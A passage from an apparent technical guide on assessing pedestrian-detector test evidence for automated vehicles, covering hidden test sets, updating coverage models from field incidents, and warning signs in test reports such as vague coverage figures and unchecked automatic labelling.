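Test data may not be independent of training data even when the two are in separate files. If a test image is an artificially fogged copy of a training photograph, the detector has already learned from that scene.

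A used test set can still show whether old failures have returned, but to accept a new version, the team needs data that the developers have not seen. Testers can use one hidden set for several attempts if they planned for this and reveal only whether each version passed or failed. Once the developers have seen the failed images, the set is no longer hidden. For up to five attempts, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of consecutive passes needed to show a 99.9% success rate from 2,995 to 4,603 per group.

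### Updating the factor model from field data

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking companies how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after release. ISO/PAS 8800 requires companies to account for weaknesses found in use when they develop their datasets.

Field data can improve the factor model. Ordinary encounters show how common each cell is, so the team can re-weight its old results. An encounter that fits no cell shows that a factor is missing a value, and a cluster of failures in a cell that passed its tests suggests that the model is missing a factor.

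Suppose several incident reports involve children on scooters, but the junction model's only poses are pedestrian, jogger and cyclist. Adding "scooter rider" creates 24 new pairs and 3,072 new cells. Pairwise coverage falls from 100% to 93%, although nobody has changed the tests or the detector. The team then has to test the new combinations and check whether its representative sample included scooter riders. If the detector fails on them, the fourth part of the stopping rule no longer holds, and the assessor has to reconsider the approval.

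The car's own records tend to leave out the most important cases, because the car does not record a pedestrian it fails to detect. To find those cases, the team needs another signal, such as the driver braking hard when the software did not, or the radar picking up an obstacle where the detector drew no box.

### Signs of a weak report

A coverage figure means little without a list of the factors and their values. The team in the scooter example could get back to 100% just by deleting "scooter rider" from the model. The figure also depends on how coverage is calculated. Stefani and colleagues describe a method that draws a boundary around all the data points and counts everything inside it as covered. If the data contain bright days and dark nights but nothing in between, dusk still counts as covered. Another method, which draws a sphere around each data point, can produce a coverage above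 100%.

A test report should state the population that a success rate describes. "99.9% of pedestrians detected" could refer to images or encounters, to all pedestrians or only adults, and to real traffic or rendered scenes. The report should also give the version of the detector, the number of failures and the number of tests. The number of tests matters because even if a detector succeeds in all 40 encounters, the result supports only a claim that its success rate is at least about 93%, at 95% confidence.

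For each condition it excludes, the report should give the reason, how often the condition occurs and what the car does when it occurs. If the report lists fog only as "out of scope", readers could remain unaware of the seven children missed in fog.

The assessor should also find out whether software labelled the images or judged the results. If an automatic labeller overlooks the same children as the detector, the test will not count them as misses. According to EASA, an AI-based tool might not need formal qualification if its users independently check all its output. If they rely on unchecked output for safety, they should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.
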